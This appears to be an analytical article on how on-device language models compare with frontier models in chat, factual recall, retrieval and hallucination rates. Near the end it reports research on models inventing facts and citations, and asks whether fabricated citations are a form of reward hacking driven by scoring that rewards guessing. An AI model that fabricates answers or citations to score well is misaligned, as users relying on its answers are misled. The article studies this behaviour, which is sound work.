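Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that local models are better suited to chat than to reasoning. This holds for the two GPT-OSS models, but the opposite is true of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. Qwen3-8B is 14 points behind the best frontier model on MMLU-Pro and 39 points behind on chat. On this evidence, a model small enough to run on a good phone is furthest behind frontier models on chat, the kind of request phone users are most likely to make.

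The settings may explain part of this. The researchers let models reason step by step on the NaturalReasoning and SuperGPQA questions but not for chat. Reasoning takes a long time on a phone, so a phone user would probably turn it off too, and the chat scores may be more realistic.

A chat score isn't an accuracy figure, though. If both models wrongly answer "Virgil van Dijk" to the question about who scored against Argentina, a judge that noticed no difference would call a tie, which counts as a success for the local model. The judge can also get facts wrong, since it has no answer key. For an open-ended prompt, correctness is only one of five criteria, so a lively answer with a factual error may beat a dull but accurate one.

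GPT-5's scores show that the measure can differ greatly from accuracy. GPT-5 beats GPT-OSS-120B by 18 points on NaturalReasoning and by 8 or 9 on the two exams, but loses to it by 7 on chat. It more likely lost because the judge preferred the way GPT-OSS-120B wrote than because it knew less about the chat topics.

The measure can also understate how often the local model is good enough. If the judge finds the large model's answer slightly better, the local model's answer counts as a failure, even if it would have satisfied the user. Two equally good models that tied on a fifth of prompts would each score only 60 percent. Qwen3-8B's score of 50.2 percent therefore means that the judge preferred the larger model's answer about half the time. Some of the small model's losing answers may still have been usable, but the study didn't count how many.

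The score also depends on the reference model. Qwen3-235B was a leading open model in August 2025, and better ones have appeared since. Repeating the test with a current frontier model as the reference would probably lower every local model's coverage, even though the local models' answers would be just as useful as before.

### Which subjects are hardest?

The study sorts its requests by occupation, and local models do worst in technical subjects. Coverage by the whole pool of local models is above 93 percent in creative fields and the humanities but about 60 percent in architecture and engineering. On NaturalReasoning alone, 40.8 percent of the architecture and engineering questions were answered correctly by at least one local model, compared with 67.3 percent in computing and mathematics and 80.4 percent in education.

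The type of question seems to matter much more than the subject. For architecture and engineering prompts in WildChat, the pool's coverage is 98.9 percent. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B reaches 88.9 percent on chat prompts for healthcare practitioners but 48.0 percent on graduate-level questions. People may ask a chatbot easier medical questions than examiners do. The chat test is also more forgiving because the model only has to match another model's answer, so the 88.9 percent is not the chance that a medical answer is correct. The data don't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

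The contrast between creative and technical work also depends on pooling the 20 models. On chat prompts, GPT-OSS-120B on its own does worst in arts, design, entertainment and media, at 84.8 percent, and best in computing and mathematics, at 93.4 percent. Creative prompts have many good answers, so at least one of the 20 models will usually give one that satisfies the judge.

### On a phone, and over several steps

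Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested models on an iPhone 16 Pro, using a smaller selection of the questions. Qwen3-4B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, got 38.0 percent right and took about 37 seconds per question. Google's Gemma 3 4B got 32.0 percent right. IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny was the fastest, at 29 seconds per question, but also the least accurate, at 28.5 percent.

Running on the phone seems to reduce accuracy. On a Mac, the same Qwen model, also at 4 bits, scored 44.5 percent, 6.5 points higher than on the phone, and answered in 3.5 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference to the phone's compression format and its lack of memory for the running text. At 8 bits, the phone's score rose to 40.5 percent, but each answer took 55 seconds. The researchers also list a 16-bit run that scored 42.5 percent, which is puzzling because 4 billion parameters at 16 bits would fill all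 of the phone's 8 GB.

The gap between 88.7 and 38.0 percent is mostly due to comparing a pool of models on large machines with one small model on a phone. The phone result is also limited because it mixes question types without giving a separate chat score and comes from a 2024 phone. Newer phones can run better models, including the heavily compressed 27-billion-parameter ones described earlier. Still, it is the study's only measurement on a phone, and it gives little support to the idea that a phone can handle nine requests in ten.

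Tasks with several steps are harder still. GAIA tests models on assistant tasks that require using tools, such as looking something up and then working with the result. On a Mac with 128 GB of memory, the best model the researchers tried completed 14.2 percent of 165 GAIA tasks. The best score on 80 command-line tasks was 37.5 percent. The same models did only about two points better on data-centre hardware, so the weakness is in the models, not the Mac. The researchers call these tests a sanity check because they include only 245 tasks.

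Ordinary conversation falls between the two kinds of test. People ask follow-up questions, correct themselves and refer to things they said earlier, and a set of single messages includes none of this. That omission could matter for compressed models, because Bonsai 2's main weakness in Bartlett's test was missing references to earlier messages.

### How fast are small models improving?

The best local model handled 23.2 percent of the requests in 2023, 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025, by the study's count. But the researchers compared models of very different sizes:

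| Year | Model | Total parameters | Machine | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | graphics card with 24 GB | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | graphics card with 48 GB | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | Mac with 128 GB | 71.3% |

From 2023 to 2024, coverage doubled while the model shrank to about a sixth of the size, so larger machines can't explain that gain. The 2025 model, however, has 15 times as many parameters as the 2024 one. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, reached 57.5 percent coverage. Better models of equal size therefore account for about 9 of the 23 points gained in 2025, and most of the rest required a bigger computer.

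The 2024 figure may also be too low. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, lists Llama 3.1 8B at 48 percent on MMLU-Pro. Microsoft's Phi 4, a 15-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, scored 71 percent and would have counted as local under the study's rules. With Phi 4 as the best model of 2024, the rise in 2025 would probably look smaller.

Qwen3-4B scored 49.6 percent in 2025, slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B a year earlier, with half the parameters. This is the most encouraging comparison for phones, because if progress continued at that rate, a phone could match the previous year's laptop model without more memory.

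Epoch AI measures progress as a delay. It asks how long ago the best frontier model performed as well as the best model that now runs on one top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. The card has 32 GB of memory and cost less than $2,500 at the time. Epoch's researchers worked out the largest model that each generation of card could hold at 4 bits per parameter, which is about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090. They then fitted a trend line to the best scores in each group and averaged the distance between the lines:

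| Measure | Average delay |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose between two chat answers) | 12.4 months |

The longest delay is on LM Arena, the only one of the four based on what people prefer in conversation. This fits a warning from Epoch's researchers that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the delay may be longer in real use than on exams. But the small models' LM Arena ratings were rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier models.

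A gaming card is far more powerful than a phone, and Epoch has no separate estimate for phone-class models, though its data include a few. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, released in August 2025, scored 61.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, about what OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, it scored 51.9 percent, a level frontier models had passed between November 2023 and February 2024, at least 17 months earlier. The scores come from different sources and may not be fully comparable, and one model isn't enough to show a trend. Still, the longer lag on MMLU-Pro is what one would expect if small models learn methods of reasoning more easily than they store facts.

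The data behind the gaming-card estimate end in August 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) has a newer figure, but it covers open-weight models (those anyone can download) of any size. Since January 2026, the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many open-weight models are much too large for a home computer, so the four-month figure can't replace the earlier estimate of 6 to 12 months.

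### Editing, summarising and dictation

Shortening an email requires much less stored knowledge than answering a question, because the facts are already in the prompt. The model still has to preserve the meaning and do what the user asked, and small models can fail at both. A request such as "cut this to 100 words and keep the dates" mostly requires following instructions, which the phone version of Bonsai failed to do about a third of the time.

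Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't report scores for summarising, rewriting or translation. The nearest category is office and administrative support, which probably includes many letters, forms and schedules. It is the local pool's weakest category of chat prompts. At least one local model matched the reference on 91.6 percent of these prompts, compared with 98.4 percent of chat prompts overall. That is still high, and the pool includes GPT-OSS-120B, so the result doesn't show that small models are bad at office work. But it doesn't support the common assumption that routine office requests are the easiest for local models.

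Apple tested its AFM 3 Core, a 3-billion-parameter model that people have on their phones, against the 2025 version. In-house graders compared the two models' answers, considering whether each one followed the instructions, was truthful and was well presented. They preferred the new model on 45.6 percent of prompts and the old one on 23.3 percent, and had no preference on the other 31.1 percent.

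That is clear progress, but it doesn't show how good the model is. Apple compared it only with its predecessor, not with a rival's model or a frontier model. An answer could win even if both answers to the prompt were wrong. The graders looked at truthfulness, but Apple didn't publish how often the on-device model's answers were true. It also reported a single result for all "general text capabilities", so a gain in rewriting could hide a loss in summarising.

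Apple's server model improved much more than its on-device model in the same kind of test. Graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent of prompts and its predecessor on 8.7 percent. The quality gap between Apple's on-device and server models has therefore probably widened in the past year, even though the on-device model got better.

Apple tested AFM 3 Core Advanced with 1 billion active parameters against its previous dictation system. Graders preferred the new model's text on 44.7 percent of samples and the old system's on 17.6 percent. They also preferred the new model on each of six narrower points, including punctuation, capturing the speaker's meaning, and the handling of "um"s and false starts. Apple didn't publish a word error rate, the usual measure of dictation, which counts wrong, missing and added words. The results therefore don't show how many words per page a user will still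 need to correct.

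## Can a small model look up facts reliably?

A language model can "look up" a fact in two ways. Working alone, it has to recall the fact from its parameters, so it depends on how much it has stored and gets the answer right only if training left a strong enough trace. If an app supplies a document with the question, the model has to find the answer in the text and repeat it, which depends on whether the app found the right document and whether the model uses it properly.

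Small models have done poorly in tests of factual recall, even when the questions and answers are short. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, asked small models 1,000 questions, half of them from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Working from memory, a model with 3 billion parameters answered 13.6 percent correctly and one with 7 billion answered 18.5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B answered 24 percent of a sample of 200 Google questions correctly. These models date from 2024, and the marking was strict, giving no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence, but the scores are still far below 90 percent.

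### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, an employer and a few other details, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Then they trained models of many sizes on the biographies and measured how much of that information each one could reproduce.

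Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Their figure therefore measures raw storage. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter is based on facts about named people, which is closer to what a lookup needs.

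A model with 3 billion parameters can store 6 billion bits (750 MB) at 2 bits per parameter, or 10.8 billion bits (1.35 GB) at 3.6 bits per parameter. A birth date within a 200-year span is one of about 73,000 possibilities and takes about 16 bits, so 6 billion bits would hold about 375 million birth dates if the model stored nothing else.

The parameters that store facts also have to hold grammar, several languages, programming and everything else the model can do. Allen-Zhu and Li reached the estimate of 2 bits when they presented each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 presentations, the models stored about half as much.

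Small models lose rare facts first because they can store only a small fraction of their training text. Liquid AI trained its phone model LFM2.5-2.6B on about 34 trillion tokens (*Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B*, 2026). At 2 bits per parameter, the model can store 5.2 billion bits, or about one bit for every 6,500 tokens of training text. A fact that appears millions of times in that text influences the parameters much more than one that appears on three web pages. The usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol is all over the internet, so a small model may well get it right. It is much less likely to get the maximum dose of a rarely prescribed drug right, although the two questions look equally simple.

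More training text doesn't seem to improve factual recall much once a model is this small. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* compares an 8-billion-parameter model with its predecessor of the same size. The company more than tripled the training text, from 12 trillion to 38 trillion tokens, and taught the new model to reason before answering. The score on the maths test MATH-500 rose from 74.8 to 88.8, but the score on a test of factual recall rose only from 7.3 to 8.7 percent.

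Compression further lowers the limit on how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing parameters in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A 3-billion-parameter model would then hold 2.1 billion bits. Newer methods that continue training after rounding probably lose less, but no method can store more information than the file contains. The two-valued Bonsai 27B has only 1.125 bits per parameter in total. That is still 30 billion bits, so it could easily know more than a 3-billion-parameter model. PrismML's "knowledge" scores don't show whether it does, because they come from a multiple-choice exam and a test of reasoning about stories, and neither tests recall without providing answer options or a text.

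### Tests that separate wrong answers from abstentions

SimpleQA Verified, from Google researchers, cuts SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates and questions with doubtful reference answers, and by evening out the topics. Both tests score a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy over all questions and its accuracy over the questions it attempted. A model with 45 percent on the first and 90 percent on the second scores 60. Both tests also report incorrect answers and unattempted questions separately, which is more useful than the combined score to someone deciding whether to trust a model.

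*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the test with the best recent data on small models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The aim was to have questions that only an expert in the field could answer. The model gets no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident.

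One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, calculates three figures from these marks:

- **Accuracy** is the number of correct answers divided by all questions.
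- **Hallucination rate** is the number of incorrect answers divided by all the questions that the model didn't get right.
- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100 percent. A model that answers none correctly, answers 40 incorrectly and declines 60 has a rate of 40 percent, even though it gives four times as many wrong answers.

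### Scores by size

The table below therefore adds wrong answers as a share of all questions, calculated from the published figures. Liquid AI tested the phone- and desktop-class models in May 2026. The Claude figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a results page from September. The Gemini figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has almost the same accuracy on both versions (67 and 68 percent), so the change of version can't explain differences as large as those in the table.

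| Model | Class | Parameters | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | phone | 4 billion | 17% | 69% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | phone | 5 billion | 7% | 79% | 85% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | phone | 7 billion | 9% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | phone | 8 billion | 8% | 59% | 64% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | phone | 8 billion | 9% | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | desktop | 21 billion | 15% | 64% | 76% |
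| Gemma 4 26B | desktop | 26 billion | 14% | 76% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | desktop | 31 billion | 19% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | frontier | not published | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | frontier | not published | 59% | 5% | 11% |

The best phone-class model in the table answers about a quarter as many questions correctly as Claude Fable 5.1. These are expert questions, so its 17 percent score doesn't predict how it would do on easier ones, such as naming capital cities. But the gap is much wider than on reasoning tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), an independent test of phone-class models at 4 bits or fewer, the 3-billion-parameter Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 96 percent on MATH-500, while no model recalled more than 15 percent of the facts on AA-Omniscience.

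Size only partly explains accuracy. Within the Gemma 4 family, accuracy rises from 7 to 8 to 14 percent as the models grow, as the storage estimates would predict. But Qwen3.5-4B beats Gemma 4 26B with less than a sixth of the parameters, so training text and methods must matter a great deal too. Accuracy also rises slowly with size. When xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its size might be responsible, since Elon Musk had just put it at 3 trillion parameters. At that size, Grok 4 is about 750 times as large as Qwen3.5-4B, but its score of 39 percent is only a little over twice as high. The facts a model gains as it grows are increasingly rare, so each one takes more parameters to add.

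Frontier models have improved quickly on this test since then, with the highest accuracy rising from 39 percent in November 2025 to 67 percent in September 2026. The claim about small models has therefore become harder to defend for looking up facts when they are compared with large models, even though small models have got much better at other things.

### Do small models guess or decline?

Most of the small models in the table guess, even when told to answer only if confident. Granite 4.0 H Tiny gave wrong answers to 85 percent of the questions and declined or partly answered only 6 percent. LFM2.5-8B-A1B answered about as many questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 33 percent.

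Liquid AI got this result through training. The predecessor, LFM2-8B-A1B, was wrong on 86 percent of the questions. The company then added a stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn a high reward on practice questions. The reward uses avg@k, which normally means the average score over several attempts at the same question. Training can therefore favour answering the questions the model usually gets right and saying "I don't know" to those it mostly gets wrong. Wrong answers fell by more than half with no loss of accuracy, so the model apparently already held usable information about which questions it could answer correctly.

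When LFM2.5-8B-A1B does answer, however, it is right only about 20 percent of the time, not counting partial answers. That is up from about 8 percent for its predecessor. Qwen3.5-4B, which hardly ever declines, is right about as often as LFM2.5-8B-A1B, while Claude Fable 5.1 is right about 74 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 93 percent. Someone with a hard factual question is less likely to get a wrong answer from LFM2.5-8B-A1B than from Qwen3.5-4B, because it declines more often, but still shouldn't believe the answers it does give.

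Other small models vary even more. According to Artificial Analysis, LFM2.5-2.6B avoids a wrong answer on 79 percent of the questions it can't answer correctly. The figure is 33 percent for Nanbeige4.2-3B, and for Qwen3.5 9B it is 24 percent in one mode and 1 percent in the other. MiniCPM5-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate on the September list, at 1 percent. No frontier model had a comparable rate until Gemini 4 Argon reached 4 percent on the new version. No model in the phone test exceeded 15 percent accuracy, so MiniCPM5-1B must leave the great majority of questions unanswered.

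Artificial Analysis gives models a lot of credit for declining to answer. Its phone benchmark averages accuracy with the share of wrong answers avoided. Artificial Analysis explains that nobody expects a small model to know obscure facts, but people need to be able to trust it. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would average 50, with 0 for accuracy and 100 for avoiding errors. Claude Fable 5.1 would get 47. The benchmark's overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which phone model to ask for a fact. LFM2.5-2.6B shares first place largely because it declines readily, and three models would rank above it without this test.

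A model's score can also depend on which build is tested. Liquid AI's own run gave LFM2.5-2.6B a net score of −29.5, but a model with the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis measured couldn't score below −21. Liquid AI reported the worse result, so vendor bias doesn't explain the gap. Artificial Analysis tests compressed builds and limits the length of each response, and either could change how often a model declines to answer.

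Reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article about a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the same company, gives a net score of −83 for the reasoning version and −75 for the non-reasoning version. In the article, Liquid AI advises against using the reasoning version for knowledge-intensive tasks and recommends it for extracting data and answering from retrieved documents.

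### Answering from a document

That advice assumes a small model can read what it is given. In a typical retrieval system, an answer goes through these steps:

1. The app or the model turns the question into a search query.
2. Search software ranks the passages in a collection. Keyword search looks for shared words and gives more weight to unusual ones. Dense search converts the query and every passage into long lists of numbers and ranks passages by how similar their numbers are to the query's.
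3. The software puts the top few passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer based on the passages.

A small model can fail to search when it needs to. The best phone-class model in the Artificial Analysis benchmark scores 77 percent on calling tools correctly. Writing a good query also takes knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't recognise an acronym will struggle to search for it.

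Giving a model more passages makes it more likely that one contains the answer, but it also uses more of the prompt space, which is especially limited on a phone. Pandey searched 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2 percent of English Wikipedia. Dense search ranked a passage containing the expected answer first for only 8.7 percent of the questions. The answer was in the top five passages for 16.3 percent and in the top 20 for 22.9 percent. But 20 passages take up around 2,700 tokens, and Artificial Analysis says that phone apps often allow fewer than 4,000 in total. Reading also takes time. On an iPhone 17 Pro, LFM2.5-2.6B needs 8 seconds to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens and write 256.

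To separate search errors from reading errors, Pandey compared three conditions: no passages, the passages that dense search returned, and a passage chosen because it contained the expected answer. Pandey also split the questions by whether each model had answered them correctly from memory.

| Model size | New answers gained, search results | New answers gained, chosen passage | Known answers kept, search results | Known answers kept, chosen passage |
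| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Without search results, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5 percent of the questions correctly and missed 81.5 percent. With search results, it correctly answered 8.0 percent of the questions it had missed before, which added 6.5 points to its accuracy (0.815 × 8.0). But it now missed 51.2 percent of the questions it had answered correctly before, which subtracted 9.5 points (0.185 × 51.2). Search therefore lowered its accuracy by about 3 points. With the chosen passage, the same calculation gives a gain of 4.2 points.

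Pandey concludes that models below about 7 billion parameters mostly can't use the right passage when they have it. This is stronger than the experiment supports, because the chosen passage may often have been the wrong one. Pandey selected any passage containing the words of the expected answer, so if the answer was "1998", a passage about a 1998 football match would qualify. The collection held only one in 50 Wikipedia articles, yet three quarters of the questions had a match, which suggests that many matches were coincidences. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15 percent of passages changed the results little, but this check wouldn't reveal the problem if most of the remaining passages shared it. About a quarter of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures were refusals or hedged replies, and some of these were the right response if the passage didn't answer the question.

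The losses on known answers are more informative, since an unrelated paragraph shouldn't stop a useful assistant from answering a question it can otherwise get right. Strict marking may account for some of these losses, as a model that quotes from a passage tends to write longer answers. Changing the instructions made little difference. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5 percent when Pandey told it to use the passages only if they helped, 12.0 percent when told to rely on them, and 19.5 percent with no passages. Llama 3.1 8B's score also fell with dense search, from 24.0 to 17.5 percent, even though it ran at full precision, so compression isn't the cause.

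These passages were mostly unhelpful rather than misleading. A passage that states a plausible wrong answer is a harder test, and the evidence on how current phone models handle it is mostly anecdotal. One user commenting on Liquid AI's article reported that LFM2.5-2.6B once fetched data in the wrong format and presented the incorrect result as fact. Gemma 4 E4B handled a similar task without the error. Another user said LFM2.5-2.6B kept repeating its mistake after being shown proof.

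Newer small models do seem to benefit from searching. Liquid AI tested several on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that require repeated searches of a fixed document collection. LFM2.5-2.6B answered 26.9 percent correctly, Qwen3.5-4B 24.5 percent and Gemma 4 E2B 8.3 percent. A model could hardly answer such questions from memory, so about a quarter correct is respectable for one that fits on a phone. But measuring how reliably a small model finds one fact on one page would require a simpler test than this and a fairer one than Pandey's, with passages that a person has confirmed contain the answer.

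### An encyclopedia on the phone

Retrieval can work offline. A phone can store documents in flash storage and search them there, so the facts don't have to be stored in the model's parameters. If Pandey's 500,000 passages are 2 percent of English Wikipedia, the whole encyclopedia comes to about 25 million passages and 2.5 billion words, or roughly 15 GB of plain text, which many phones have room for.

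The search index can take up more space than the text. The dense search in Pandey's experiment represents each passage with 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, an index of the full encyclopedia would need about 100 GB, several times the size of the text. Storing each number in one byte would cut this to about 26 GB but would make the search somewhat less accurate. A keyword index is much smaller, but in Pandey's test keyword search found the answer in its top five results for 10.5 percent of the questions, compared with 16.3 percent for dense search.

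Storing only part of the encyclopedia saves space but tends to remove the entries a small model needs most. Pandey also tried 500 questions about obscure subjects, and no search method found any answers in the random 2 percent sample. An app developer would more likely keep the most popular articles, which cover the facts a small model has the best chance of knowing already.

A stored collection also goes out of date. It has nothing newer than the day it was downloaded, and the model's knowledge ends earlier, when its developers collected the training text. If the two disagree about who runs a company, the document is usually the better source, but the model has to use it instead of what it learned in training. SimpleQA leaves out facts that change, so even a perfect score on it wouldn't show how well a model handles them.

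### A shop's holiday hours

Suppose someone asks a phone on 24 December whether the local pharmacy opens on the 26th. A phone-class model working from memory can't answer reliably, because the owner may have set the hours last week. A frontier model without search can't either, so the larger model is no more likely to be right. The best response is to decline to answer. A model that guesses will probably give plausible hours, such as "10 to 4", which could lead the person to make a wasted trip.

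The offline encyclopedia doesn't cover individual shops, but the search software will still return its closest matches, perhaps an article about the pharmacy chain and one about Boxing Day. The model should reply that neither gives the shop's hours. Pandey's results suggest that small models handle unhelpful passages badly, so the answer could be worse with the encyclopedia than without it.

If the pharmacy emailed customers its Christmas hours, the email may already be on the phone. A small model needs almost no stored knowledge to find it and read one line, and can do so without a connection. This suits a small model better than any of the other ways of looking up the hours. The app still has to pick this year's email rather than last year's.

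With a connection, the on-device model can search the web. The results might include the pharmacy's regular hours, a notice from the previous December, the current notice, and perhaps an AI-written summary of all three, such as Google's AI Overviews. Only the current notice answers the question, so the model has to check the date on each notice and recognise that the regular hours don't apply. A frontier model reading the same pages has the same facts, so any advantage it has comes from reading more carefully rather than knowing more. If the connection drops before the search finishes, neither an on-device model nor a person with a browser can find the notice, and the most useful thing the phone can show is the pharmacy's number.

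## Why do large models still give wrong answers, and how often?

Frontier models recall far more facts than phone-class models, but no model can recall every fact, and most will guess when they can't. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, attribute the missing facts to how models learn from text and the guessing to how developers score the answers afterwards.

### Facts that follow no pattern

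Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, which they learn from their training text. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model whose training text never mentioned it can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove that this happens even if the training text contains no errors.

The proof compares writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do the simpler task, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and a tester can count everything above some cut-off as "valid". Suppose half the test statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The model will misjudge many of the birthdays, since a wrong date looks just like a right one. The proof turns this into a minimum for the errors the model makes when it writes:

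error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

The last two terms are small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and a model that has just been trained on text tends to be well calibrated.

A simpler rule applies to one-off facts such as birthdays. The share a model gets wrong is expected to be at least as large as the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model would be expected to invent at least 20 percent of them. The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

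This minimum applies only before the later stages of training, which can teach a model to decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof of a stronger claim, that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be nearly useless, so the practical problem is to make a model decline without losing much of what it can do.

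### Why guessing scores better than declining

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with factual errors.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − L × (1 − p) on average. This is better than saying "I don't know" only if p is above L ÷ (1 + L).

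| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model can raise its score by guessing. A thousand blind guesses at people's birthdays would add about three right answers, and the 997 wrong ones would not lower the score.

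*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6 percent and wrong on 76.8 percent. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 percent and wrong on 20.8 percent, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's error rate also depended on the instructions. When they offered credit only for correct answers, it guessed almost every time, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent and its wrong answers to 76.7 percent.

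The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and compared its two answers. It gave the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
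| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Most users would probably prefer the safer versions, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank them all lower. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. With the scoring rule stated, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Stating the rule wasn't enough by itself, because without the safeguard all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points. A program that always declined to answer would have scored higher.

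### Is the marking really to blame?

The arithmetic shows that guessing is rewarded, but not that models learned to guess for this reason. Testing that would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The closest example is Liquid AI's phone model, which gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor after training meant to discourage guessing. The company also changed other things between the two versions, so the result supports the theory but doesn't isolate the cause.

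Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the theory on fake citations by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 percent in versions that had only initial training on text and 56.7 percent in those with further training. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the versions with further training.

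Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven", although that result looks like strong support. The theory also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. Further training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that more often supplies the citations it was asked for will also invent more of them. The models tested had 8 to 72 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

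Human raters might also give models an incentive to invent facts. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a common training method in which raters choose the better of two answers. In its mathematical model, a system that lacks the facts invents plausible ones because this gives it a chance of winning the comparison. If that is right, changing how benchmarks score answers would not fully solve the problem.

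Better marking also helps only if a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that current models can do this well enough. A model that reports 60 percent confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors.

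The usual measure of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues find that published results for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model scoring 0.71 must withhold 52 percent of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent. At 0.85 it must still withhold about 28 percent, and the share becomes negligible only above 0.95.

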